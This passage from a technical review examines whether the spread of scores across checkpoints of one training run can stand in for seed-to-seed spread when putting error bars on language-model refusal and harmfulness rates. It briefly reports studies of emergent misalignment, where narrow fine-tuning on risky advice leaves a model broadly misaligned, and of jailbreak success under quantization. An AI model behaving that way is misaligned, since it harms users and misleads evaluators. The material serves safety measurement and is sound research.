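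At an ordinary learning rate, SGD may take an extremely long time to cross a barrier between minima. Mandt and colleagues note that the waiting time typically grows exponentially with the barrier's height. In one dimension with constant noise, the exponent is the height divided by εb²/(2S), and this divisor is 0.001 in the one-parameter example at a learning rate of 0.02. If the loss in that example had a second minimum behind a barrier only 0.01 high, and the top of the barrier curved as sharply as the minimum, SGD would take about 7 million updates on average to cross it, or 7,000 passes through the data. At half the learning rate, it would take about 300 billion updates.

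### Evidence from language models

Fehlauer and colleagues measured how language models with different seeds diverge during pretraining. They used five seeds at each of five model sizes, from the runs that van der Wal and colleagues had assembled. At a series of checkpoints, they computed the KL divergence between pairs of models' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) at 4,662 positions in held-out text.

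| Training steps | Differences between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Barely change | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Shrink sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Grow sharply | To use the preceding text |
| After 2,000 | Shrink slowly | To use longer contexts |

The loss fell throughout, even while the models were becoming less alike. A developer who watched one run would see steady improvement but could not tell that other seeds were improving in different ways.

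Larger models became similar again more quickly in the last phase, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues found the same broad pattern on a grammar test, and the last two phases also appeared in MultiBERT, a set of BERT models trained with different seeds. Seeds might matter less for frontier models if the trend with size continued, but the largest model in these experiments had only 410 million weights.

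The average also hides large differences between kinds of text. Models agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but on infrequent tokens they disagreed more at the end of training than at the beginning. Harmful requests in unusual phrasing may resemble infrequent tokens in this respect, since training includes few similar examples, but Fehlauer and colleagues did not test refusals.

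Researchers disagree about which random choices matter most. Fort and colleagues varied the initial weights and the data order separately in image classifiers. Both made predictions more diverse. The initial weights had the larger effect, and the effect of data order grew with the learning rate. A 2026 blog post, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, reports a small test of the same question on a language model with 163 million weights, using three groups of three runs. The random numbers used after initialisation mainly controlled dropout.

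| What varied | Standard deviation of the test loss, recalculated |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and later randomness | 0.0190 |
| Initial weights only | 0.0085 |
| Later randomness only | 0.0061 |

The post gives 0.0155, 0.0121 and 0.0087, but the last two figures omit a division by the number of runs. The recalculated values use the post's losses and the usual formula for a sample. The post concludes that initial weights account for most of the variation. But even if the two sources were equally important, with three runs per group the variance from initial weights would exceed the variance from the other source by at least the observed margin about a third of the time. Chang and colleagues, with far more runs, found no detectable benefit from sharing either the initial weights or the data order.

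In the post, repeating the baseline with the same seed on a different machine produced exactly the same weights, so rounding differences between runs are not inevitable. But an exact repeat adds no information about the spread across seeds.

### A sampler that moves more freely

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest evidence against isolated basins. The study used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which computes gradients on the whole training set and draws from the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. On CIFAR-10, it ran three chains (sequences of draws) from different initial weights. Each chain had 240 draws after a discarded initial period, and each draw took 70,248 gradient steps. The total computation equaled more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

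Izmailov and colleagues compared the chains using the statistic R̂, which divides the variance of all the chains' pooled draws by the average variance within a chain. A value of 1 means that one chain varies as much as all of them together. R̂ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and for 98% on IMDB, a set of film reviews that the network classified as positive or negative. R̂ was much higher for some individual weights, so the chains explored different regions of weight space even though their predictions varied in similar ways.

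A single chain also reached regions that looked like separate basins in a two-dimensional slice of weight space. With the same total computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. For many predictions, a long enough run of a good enough sampler can therefore replace several runs.

A single run may work less well for a benchmark score than for individual predictions. Averaging over many test items shrinks the independent variation within each chain, but not a small difference between chains that shifts most predictions in the same direction. The score could therefore have a high R̂ even when nearly every individual prediction has a low one.

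Ordinary SGD doesn't explore this widely. A single SGD network predicted the same class as HMC on 85.5% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 91.5% for the average of 50 separately trained networks. One run of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds artificial noise to SGD, also reached 91.5%, but it took 10,000 epochs. A run that long is not a practical substitute for training with five seeds when a developer fine-tunes for only five epochs.

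*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, still uses Fort and colleagues' account to explain why groups of separately trained networks outperform approximations built around one minimum. Izmailov and colleagues' results are compatible with that account if the barriers hinder SGD at ordinary training lengths but not every possible sampler.

### How many checkpoints count

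Even within one basin, a run has to produce enough independent checkpoints for their standard deviation to be reliable. Five fine-tuning epochs supply about five independent draws. With five independent draws from a Gaussian, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

A falling learning rate further reduces the number of independent draws, because the gap between them (about 2/(εa) updates for curvature a) widens as the learning rate ε falls. Suppose the one-parameter example runs for ten passes, or 10,000 updates, while the learning rate falls linearly from 0.02 to zero. Summing the learning rates over all updates and multiplying by a/2 gives about 50 independent draws for the whole run. The last tenth of the run contributes only half a draw, however many checkpoints the developer saves there.

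The developer therefore has to choose between two flawed sets of checkpoints. Those from the end of the run resemble the released model but are nearly identical to one another. Earlier checkpoints are more independent, but they were produced at a different learning rate, and the model may still have been improving.

### The learning rate sets the width

The covariance Σ of the iterates around a minimum satisfies

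ΣA + AΣ = (ε/S) BBᵀ

where A contains the curvatures and BBᵀ is the gradient-noise covariance. If Σ solves this equation at a learning rate of ε, then Σ/2 solves it at ε/2, because both sides become half as large. Halving the learning rate therefore halves the variance of the iterates in every direction and reduces their standard deviation by 29%. In the one-parameter example, the standard deviation of the harmfulness rate would fall from 1.6 points to 1.1.

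Differences between basins don't follow this rule. If V is the variance of the scores at the centres of the basins that different seeds reach, and c is a constant for the variance within a basin, then roughly

variance over checkpoints = cε

variance over seeds = V + cε

With V = 9 and cε = 1, in squared percentage points, the seed spread is 3.2 times the checkpoint spread. Halving the learning rate late in training, once the basin is set, shrinks the checkpoint spread by 29% but reduces the seed spread only from 3.16 to 3.08 points, so the ratio rises to 4.4. A multiplier that corrects the checkpoint spread at one learning rate will therefore be wrong at another.

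Adaptive optimisers change the formula as well as the multiplier. Near a minimum the average gradient is close to zero, so the root-mean-square gradient by which AdamW divides each step is about b/√S. Using the resulting step size in Mandt and colleagues' equation for rescaled SGD gives an iterate variance of

εb / (2a√S)

in place of εb²/(2Sa). This ignores weight decay, the lag in the running average and the effect of momentum. Halving the learning rate still halves the variance, but doubling the minibatch size now reduces it by 29% instead of 50%. In the one-parameter example, AdamW at a learning rate of 0.02 would have about three times the iterate variance of plain SGD.

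AdamW can also affect which basin a run reaches. Kwok and colleagues found that weight decay and Adam, on which AdamW is based, each made ResNet training more sensitive to small early changes. Larger minibatches and slower learning-rate warmup made it less sensitive, but no setting they tried removed the barriers between networks that differed at initialisation.

The halving rule fails when gradient noise is heavy-tailed. Blanchet and colleagues describe the final weights of SGD when the probability of a gradient larger than r falls roughly as r^(−α), with α between 1 and 2. For a loss with a single minimum, the typical distance from that minimum scales approximately as ε^(1 − 1/α), where ε is the learning rate. With α = 1.5, halving the learning rate reduces the distance by 21% rather than 29%, and the variance of the weights is infinite at either rate.

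A harmfulness rate still has a finite variance because it must lie between 0 and 1, but much of the movement now comes from rare, large jumps. A short series of checkpoints will often fall between jumps and make the run look more stable than it is.

### What the missing variation does to an interval

The first section modeled a score using the recipe mean μ, the run effect R and the checkpoint effect C. Suppose R and C are Gaussian, R has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, and C has a standard deviation of 1 point within a run. To favor the method, suppose also that the developer knows the within-run standard deviation exactly and that the test adds no noise.

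The developer reports the final score plus or minus 1.96 × 1 points as a 95% interval for μ. The final score differs from μ by R + C, whose standard deviation is √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 points. The interval contains μ only when the final score is within 1.96 points of μ, or 0.62 standard deviations, which happens 46% of the time. For 95% coverage, the interval would have to extend 6.2 points either way.

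Averaging more checkpoints lowers coverage further. With 20 independent checkpoints, the standard error of their mean is 1/√20 = 0.22 points, so the interval extends only 0.44 points either way. The mean is still shifted from μ by R, and its total standard deviation is √(9 + 0.05) = 3.01 points, so coverage falls to 12%. As the number of checkpoints grows, the interval shrinks toward μ + R, the long-run average of this run, and its coverage of μ approaches zero.

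The loss of coverage depends on how large the run effect is compared with the checkpoint effect:

| Standard deviation of R (that of C is 1) | Final score ± 1.96 checkpoint standard deviations | Mean of 20 checkpoints ± 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 58% |
| 1 | 83% | 33% |
| 2 | 62% | 17% |
| 3 | 46% | 12% |

Correlation between checkpoints lowers these figures further. In the one-parameter example at the matched learning rate, checkpoints from a single pass had 43% of the full within-run variance. The same shortfall would reduce the 46% in the last row to 32%.

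Adding item-sampling error widens the interval, but the extra width comes from the choice of prompts and does not account for R. At a harmfulness rate of 5% on 440 prompts, item-sampling error is about 1.0 percentage point. Including it in both the score and the interval raises coverage only from 46% to 60%.

### Fine-tuning from a shared base

Most developers who run safety fine-tuning start every run from the same pretrained model. This is the most favorable setting for using a single run, because the random early phase that sends runs into different basins happened during pretraining. If all the fine-tuning runs stay in one basin, V may be small and the checkpoint spread may be close to the seed spread.

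Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are orders of magnitude more stable under small changes than randomly initialised ones. Chang and colleagues' results suggest the same for refusals, because safety-trained copies of one pretrained model failed on much the same prompts. If the run effect in fine-tuning were half the size of the checkpoint effect, the simple interval around the final score would have 92% coverage, which is good enough for most purposes.

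However, language models fine-tuned from the same base can still end in distinct basins, as Juneja and colleagues found in work that Kwok and colleagues cite. Kwok and colleagues also found that more pretraining doesn't always make fine-tuning more stable. They fine-tuned MultiBERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, then measured the barriers that small changes caused. On two of the five language tasks, the barriers were highest for the most heavily pretrained checkpoint. Longer pretraining could also make OLMo, a more modern language model, less stable when they fine-tuned it on maths problems.

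The distance between two sets of weights does not reliably show whether a loss barrier separates them. Distance was closely related to barrier height in image classifiers, but Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation in fine-tuned language models. Testing for a shared basin therefore requires training at least two models and measuring the loss along the straight line between their weights. Even if the loss stays flat along that line, the models can still give different answers to individual examples.

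Even when all seeds end in the same basin, with no barriers between them, a short fine-tuning run misses part of the variation across seeds because the effect of its data order has not had time to fade. Along a nearly flat direction, a run at a constant learning rate is still a random walk from the base model when training stops. The variance among checkpoints from the second half of that walk is, on average, one twelfth of the variance of the final weights across seeds. For a score that changes linearly in that direction, the checkpoint spread would be only 29% of the seed spread, and the interval around the final score would cover the recipe mean 43% of the time.

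Failures that occur in only some training runs are even harder to detect from one run. If a developer had happened to train just one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's two successful Greek-reasoning models, they could have detected the risk of failure only if that model's checkpoints showed signs of it, even though the run itself had succeeded.

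## Measured comparisons of checkpoint spread and seed spread

Theory doesn't predict how large the run effect is compared with the checkpoint effect, so researchers have to train one recipe several times, save checkpoints from every run, and compare the checkpoint spread with the seed spread. The closest published comparisons are from pretraining and use tests of knowledge, reasoning and code.

### Twenty runs of one model

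The best evidence for using checkpoint spread as a substitute for seed spread comes from *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025). To find out which benchmarks reliably distinguish better language models from worse ones, they needed a way to measure chance variation in each benchmark's score without much compute. They trained 20 models with one billion weights, each on five times the compute-optimal amount of text for its size. Ten runs differed only in their initial weights and the other ten only in data order. Training them took 23,000 GPU-hours, which is a small amount for a laboratory, but training 20 models at frontier scale would take a prohibitive amount of compute.

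Heineman and colleagues then calculated four kinds of noise for each benchmark:

- Initialisation noise: average each run's scores over its last n checkpoints, then take the standard deviation of these averages across the runs with different initial weights.
- Data-order noise: do the same for the runs with different data orders.
- Whole-run variation: take the average absolute change in score between consecutive checkpoints over an entire run, and subtract the average improvement.
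- Checkpoint noise: take the standard deviation of the scores of the last n checkpoints of one run.

For this comparison, they set n to 20 and divided the standard deviations by the benchmark's mean score. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise had an R² of 0.82 with initialisation noise, 0.86 with data-order noise and 0.95 with whole-run variation. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains. They adopted relative checkpoint noise as their standard measure because of these results and because it requires no extra training.

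One study computed a signal-to-noise ratio for each benchmark by dividing the largest gap between any two models' scores by the checkpoint spread. This ratio accounted for 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often small models ranked training corpora in the same order as larger models did. Checkpoint spread can therefore rank benchmarks by how noisy they are. A developer could use it to find the steadier of two refusal tests, provided the same relationship holds for safety tests.

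Heineman and colleagues also advise on how many checkpoints to use. They repeatedly drew subsets of the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, and recorded how often a subset's standard deviation came within 20% of the value for all 30. They judged 20 checkpoints adequate for 34 of 39 benchmarks. This test is lenient because a subset of 20 contains two thirds of the checkpoints it is compared with. The standard deviation of 20 independent Gaussian draws comes within 20% of the true value only 78% of the time, and the rate is lower for correlated checkpoints.

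The method did badly on MMLU, where subsets of 20 checkpoints came close enough 54% of the time, and on the average over all tasks, where they did so 8% of the time. One aberrant checkpoint probably explains both results. Subsets of five came within 100% of the full value in 83% of draws, which matches the 83% chance that five checkpoints drawn from 30 leave out any particular one. If so, the standard deviation for these two scores depends on a single checkpoint and is a poor summary of the run's ordinary fluctuation.

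### What the correlation leaves open

The correlation between checkpoint spread and seed spread doesn't change if every seed spread is multiplied by the same number. Suppose three benchmarks have checkpoint spreads of 0.5, 1 and 2 points. R² is 1 whether their seed spreads are 0.5, 1 and 2 points or 2.5, 5 and 10 points. In the second case, an error bar based on checkpoint spread would be a fifth of the correct width on every benchmark.

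Even with a high R², the ratio of the two spreads can also differ between benchmarks, because the spreads cover a wide range. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, relative checkpoint noise runs from 0.004 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, to 0.539 on a set of 500 competition maths problems. If both kinds of spread vary this much and the fit is on a logarithmic scale, then at an R² of 0.82 the seed spread of a typical benchmark still differs from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.8.

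Initialisation noise, as Heineman and colleagues define it, differs from seed spread because averaging 20 checkpoints removes most of the checkpoint effect C and leaves mainly the run effect R. Averaging helps because a comparison of single final scores would include C on both sides, which would produce some correlation automatically. But the average still retains some of the checkpoint spread, 1/√20 or 22% if the checkpoints are independent. In that case, even if R were zero on every benchmark, initialisation noise would be 22% of checkpoint noise and the two would correlate perfectly.

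Dividing both the checkpoint spread and the seed spread by the mean score also raises the correlation between them. Both relative spreads will tend to be larger on a benchmark where models score 4% than on one where they score 80%, even if the spreads in percentage points are unrelated.

### Seed spread and the number of questions

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured seed spread directly on larger models in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with the Llama 2 architecture on 210 billion tokens each, varying only the initial weights. They tested 21 checkpoints from each run on 13 benchmarks, one of them in two formats. They then calculated the standard deviation across seeds at each checkpoint and averaged it over the 21 checkpoints.

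Madaan and colleagues report that seed spread is generally well below the 95% interval for item-sampling error. However, this compares one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors. Dividing the interval by 1.96 puts the two on the same footing:

| Benchmark | Questions | Seed spread, in points | Item-sampling standard error, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.41 | 1.02 | 0.4 |
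| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.4 |
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 | 0.5 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.9 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 1.1 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| Big Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 1.6 |

The ratio ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 across all the benchmarks and exceeds 1 on five of them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the training variation in their fine-tuning runs at roughly twice the sampling error, which is higher than any of these ratios. Independent errors can't produce a spread larger than the item-sampling standard error, so the results for MMLU, Big Bench Hard and MATH point to real differences between runs.

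Seed spread also depends on the test format. On standard MMLU, where the model picks a letter, these models scored at about chance level. When Madaan and colleagues instead took the most probable answer text as the model's choice, the mean score rose from 25.9% to 37.5% and the seed spread fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points.

Madaan and colleagues kept the data order fixed, but this may have hidden little of the variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained three groups of five models, each with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources acted independently, varying both should have given about 0.0105. Either source alone may therefore produce most of the variation, although five runs per group are too few to establish this.

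The figures from Madaan and colleagues also suggest another explanation for the correlation in *Signal and Noise*. Each changed answer moves the score further on a short test, so every kind of spread is larger. Across their 14 sets of scores, relative seed spread and relative item-sampling error have an R² of 0.81 on a logarithmic scale. Using a linear scale or not dividing by the mean gives an R² between 0.64 and 0.87. Item-sampling error, which is calculated from only the score and the number of questions, predicts which benchmarks have a large seed spread about as well as checkpoint noise did in *Signal and Noise*. This comparison is approximate because the two studies used different models and benchmarks.

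The number of questions doesn't fully explain checkpoint noise. Heineman and colleagues' largest benchmark was their version of AutoBencher, with over 30,000 questions written by a language model. It had more checkpoint noise than a 300-question sample from ARC Easy, the easier set of ARC science questions. Checkpoint noise therefore reflects something about a benchmark that the item-sampling formula leaves out.

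### Estimates of the ratio

Heineman and colleagues plot the spreads for each benchmark but don't state the ratio between them. They released their models and evaluation results (the Allen Institute for AI's *signal-and-noise* dataset), so other researchers should be able to calculate it. *DataDecide* (2025), a collection of models trained on 25 corpora, could provide more ratios because it includes three seeds even for its largest runs.

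Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) made a small direct comparison in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They tested whether a short phase of training on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, makes later pretraining more effective. They trained most of their recipes only once. They called a gain "stable" if its mean over the second half of training exceeded its standard deviation across the checkpoints in that period. This rule uses checkpoint spread in place of seed spread.

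As a check, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models with three billion weights using three seeds. The runs had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the standard deviation across checkpoints was 0.5 points. The standard deviation of the three averages is 0.25. Each average covers six checkpoints, so if these were independent, checkpoint noise alone would give a standard deviation of 0.5/√6, or 0.20. There is little sign of differences between runs beyond checkpoint noise, so the spread across seeds at a single late checkpoint would be close to the spread across checkpoints.

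This result favours substituting checkpoints for repeated runs, but it is imprecise. With three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the averages is 0.13 to 1.6 points. The checkpoint spread also includes any improvement during the second half of training, so it may overstate the random fluctuation.

Comparing different studies gives a less favourable answer. On ARC Challenge, the harder set, Heineman and colleagues saw a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion weights. If the checkpoint scores were independent Gaussian draws, that range would imply a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, because the expected range of 30 such draws is 4.1 standard deviations. Madaan and colleagues found a seed spread about twice as large on the same benchmark, 0.87 points at the end of training. If the true ratio were 2, coverage of the simple 95% interval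 around the final score would fall to 67%. But the models differed in size and training data, and correlation between checkpoints would narrow their range, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

None of these studies included a safety test, and the ratio may be higher for refusals, which pretraining does little to constrain. Seed spread was nearly four times the limit for independent errors in the jailbreak results of Chang and colleagues, compared with at most 1.6 times the limit in the results of Madaan and colleagues.

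### Learning-rate schedules and emergent misalignment

The closest evidence from safety research concerns emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (June 2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues asked whether changing the learning-rate schedule could lead fine-tuning to a different minimum, where the model would learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Some runs used a cosine schedule, with or without restarts, after a warm-up of 5, 30 or 80 steps out of about 300. Others used a cyclical schedule.

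Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest such gap in score would indicate a possible alternative minimum. A language model judged the answers on two scales from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for harmlessness. These are the results for questions about harmful subjects, each answered 100 times:

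| Number of questions | Largest gap in alignment score | Largest gap in harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The gaps shrank because the same models were tested on more questions. On the 24 prompts from the original research on emergent misalignment, the gaps were 16 and 17 points. Those prompts are eight questions in three formats, so they provide less independent information than 24 separate questions would. Generating 100 answers to each question doesn't make up for having so few questions. A researcher who relied on this test alone could easily mistake item-sampling error for a difference between training runs.

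The schedules could produce substantially different scores even though the gaps at 320 questions are small. Runs with lower training loss generally had worse alignment, and the measure counts only pairs of runs that go against this trend. It therefore leaves out even a large difference in score when the run with lower training loss has the lower score. At 320 questions, training loss had a correlation of 0.84 with the alignment score and 0.75 with the harmlessness score.

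Different schedules are also not a substitute for different seeds. The schedule is part of the recipe, so changing it can shift the recipe mean μ as well as the run effect R, which could make the spread across schedules larger than the seed spread. It could also be smaller, because the runs may share the same initial adapter weights and data order. Zhang and colleagues report no repeats with new seeds.

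Their result is still mildly encouraging for methods that use a single run. A new schedule changes the path of the weights from the first few updates, and the cyclic schedules raise the learning rate to help the model leave a minimum. If small disturbances regularly sent this fine-tune to minima with very different behaviour, some of these runs would probably have shown it. But this evidence covers only one model and one dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that a second seed changed the verdict on emergent misalignment for three of their twelve models.

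### Averaging checkpoints

Some researchers treat fluctuation between checkpoints as a nuisance to remove. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters through pretraining on Japanese, English and code. Scores kept fluctuating between checkpoints in eight of nine task categories, and larger models were not reliably steadier. For the largest model, the standard deviation over the last 20% of checkpoints was 0.5 to 2.9 points in these eight categories and 0.6 points for the overall score.

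That difference is what we would expect if the categories fluctuated independently, since their standard deviations would then imply 0.6 points for the overall score, which matches the observed value. If they all rose and fell together, the overall standard deviation would be about 1.7 points. Checkpoint fluctuation therefore largely cancels when a developer averages over several kinds of task. Differences between seeds may not cancel, because one seed could produce a model that is slightly better at everything. The ratio of seed spread to checkpoint spread could then be higher for a composite score than for any of its parts.

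Nishida and colleagues reduced the fluctuation by averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints. If the weights are close together, the score is nearly linear in them, so the averaged model scores about the same as the original checkpoints do on average. Averaging reduced the standard deviation of the overall score from 0.6 to 0.4 points and raised its mean from 47.7 to 48.3.

*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) applied the same technique, which it calls merging, to models with up to eight billion weights. It measured how consistently scores rose during training with Kendall's rank correlation, which equals 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher. Merging four checkpoints increased this measure of stability on 13 of 14 benchmarks and slightly reduced it on the other, MMLU. On CMATH, a set of Chinese school maths problems, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.70.

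Wang and colleagues describe each checkpoint as an ideal set of weights plus random noise. If the noise is independent between checkpoints, averaging N checkpoints divides the noise variance by N. But the ideal weights are specific to one run, and another seed would have its own. In the model of a safety score, merging checkpoints this way reduces C and leaves R unchanged.

Merging checkpoints can still make a recipe's results more reproducible if the developer releases the merged model. Suppose R has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and C has one of 1 point. Merging five checkpoints with independent noise would reduce the seed spread from 1.12 to 0.67 points. If R instead had a standard deviation of 3 points, the seed spread would fall only from 3.16 to 3.03 points. A developer with one run can see that merging smooths the curve, but can't tell which of these cases applies.

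Wang and colleagues also state that merging reduces variance between runs. As evidence, they compare three models, each trained on a different corpus, with one meant mainly to improve at maths, one at code and one at knowledge. The models' score curves often crossed before merging, but afterwards the model trained on the relevant corpus was consistently ahead. Each corpus was used for only one run, so the comparison doesn't measure seed spread. The smoother curves make it easier to see which of the three models scored higher, but retraining them with new seeds could still change the order.

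## Refusal rates, rare harms and attack success as functions of the weights

Safety scores are often close to zero, unlike most scores in the published comparisons of checkpoints with seeds. Some safety scores count an attack as successful if any of many attempts works, and others use prompts that a tester found by searching against one particular model. These differences change how a score responds to the weights, so an interval for the score can be wrong even if the iterates accurately describe the uncertainty in the weights.

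### Refusal as a threshold

At temperature zero, a model either refuses a prompt or fulfils it, but the tendency behind that decision is continuous. A prompt's margin is the distance between this tendency and the threshold at which the decision changes. If a change in the weights moves the tendency by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ, a prompt with margin m flips with probability

Φ(−m/σ)

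where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. The probability is 31% for a margin of half σ, 2.3% for 2σ and 0.003% for 4σ. Small weight changes therefore flip borderline prompts and leave the rest alone.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests this formula on reward models, which judge which of two answers is better. The models are quantized, meaning each weight is stored with fewer bits, which changes all the weights slightly. For models that output a single score, the formula typically overestimated the number of flips by 20% to 45%, but it correctly predicted where they occur. In one set of tests, at least 95.7% of flips had margins below 2σ. *QuantiBias* (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why quantization made biased answers more common in its tests but left refusals intact, attributing the latter to the refusals' large margins.

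Label changes in opposite directions cancel in the average harmfulness rate. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 8-bit copies on 562 harmful requests. The label changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests, but the harmfulness rate changed by only 0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, none of them significant.

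Label changes cancel less completely when a weight change pushes many margins the same way. Kaya also made six random perturbations of Llama-3.2-3B, each as large as the rounding error of its 4-bit copy, and tested them on 400 jailbreak prompts. The share of prompts the model fulfilled changed by −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a mean of −1.1 and a standard deviation of 5.0. The 4-bit copy itself changed 67 labels. If the random perturbations changed about as many labels, and each change was independent and equally likely to go either way, the standard deviation would be only √67/400, or 2.0 points.

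The direction of a weight change therefore matters as well as its size. The actual rounding error lowered the share of requests fulfilled by 10.3 points, from 45.0% to 34.8%. When the error was halved, it barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text, but the share still fell by 5.8 points. Researchers usually judge an approximate posterior by the quality of its predictions, and this check could easily miss an error in the directions that affect refusal. These figures don't estimate the spread across checkpoints, because rounding error differs from SGD noise.

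### Where the delta method works

The delta method treats the score as a linear function of the weights. This fails for a single prompt at temperature zero, because the score is 0 or 1 and its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold. The method therefore gives a variance of zero even for a prompt with a margin of σ, which flips 16% of the time.

An average over many prompts changes much more smoothly than a single prompt's outcome, because the prompts have different margins and a small shift moves only some of them across the threshold. When Kaya multiplied the rounding error by factors from −1 to 2, the share of jailbreak prompts that Llama fulfilled changed almost linearly, but that share was near the middle of its range. Closer to 0% or 100%, few prompts are near the threshold, and the slope changes quickly.

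Suppose that margins are Gaussian across prompts with standard deviation 1, and that each new draw of the weights shifts every margin by the same amount, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2. The harmfulness rate is then Φ(c + u), where u is the shift towards compliance and Φ(c) is the rate at the average weights.

| Rate at the average weights | Delta-method 95% interval | Central 95% of actual rates |
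|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34.4% to 65.6% | 34.8% to 65.2% |
| 5% | 1.0% to 9.0% | 2.1% to 10.5% |
| 0.5% | −0.1% to 1.1% | 0.15% to 1.45% |

At a rate of 50%, the linear approximation is nearly exact. At 0.5%, its interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper end is well below the highest plausible rates, which matter most for safety. Both columns use the same distribution of weights, so the error comes entirely from the linear approximation.

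The slope can also be close to zero over a wide region and then become very steep. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions and tested them on 80 harmful requests. The attack success rate stayed low near the original weights, in a region they call a "safety basin", and then rose abruptly. Refusal behaviour is similar throughout this basin, which needn't coincide with a basin of the training loss. Checkpoints inside it would have nearly identical scores, and we couldn't tell from those scores how close the edge was. Kaya's larger shifts are compatible with this, because jailbreak prompts probably have smaller margins than plain harmful requests.

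### Zero harmful answers

Suppose a developer tests 20 late checkpoints of one run on the same 500 prompts and finds no harmful answers. An error bar based on the spread between checkpoints would then have zero width. Resampling the answers doesn't help, since every resample of 500 zeros is also 500 zeros. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals and intervals based on a normal distribution both had poor coverage for small tests.

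If a single checkpoint gives no harmful answers to n independent prompts, the "rule of three" gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 3/n on its true rate of harmful answers. For 500 prompts, the limit is 0.6%. If the true rate is p, the probability of no harmful answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report no complications, for series of more than 30 patients.

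This limit is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% error probability at its upper end, so its upper limit is higher, at 0.74% by the exact Clopper-Pearson method and 0.76% by the Wilson formula. Both lower limits are zero.

Counting all 20 checkpoints as separate evidence would give 10,000 trials and an upper limit of 0.03%, which is far too low. The checkpoints have similar weights and are tested on the same prompts, so they tend to fulfil or refuse the same ones. Suppose every checkpoint fulfils the same 0.3% of prompts in the wider population and refuses the rest. A random set of 500 prompts has a 22% chance (0.997⁵⁰⁰) of containing none of the prompts they fulfil. All 20 checkpoints would then score zero, although the true rate is ten times the upper limit.

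Giving each checkpoint its own 500 prompts would produce 10,000 independent prompts. The 0.03% limit would then be valid for the average rate over those checkpoints, but it would still not cover other seeds. If some runs produce a model with an obvious safety failure and the rest do not, each run counts as a single trial, however many checkpoints it supplies. With m clean runs, the upper limit q on the share of failing runs solves (1 − q)ᵐ = 0.05. It is 95% for one run, 45% for five and 14% for twenty.

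The strength of evidence from a clean test also depends on which rates are in question. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a higher harm rate p₁ with a lower one p₀. After n independent prompts without a harmful answer, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts, this factor is about 0.07 for rates of 1% and 0.5%, so a clean result is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it is 0.77, which hardly changes the odds. If a tester wrongly used n = 10,000 for the 20 checkpoints, the factor for 0.1% and 0.05% would fall to about 0.007, and the same weak evidence would appear to favor the lower rate by roughly 150 to 1.

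### Success in any of k attempts

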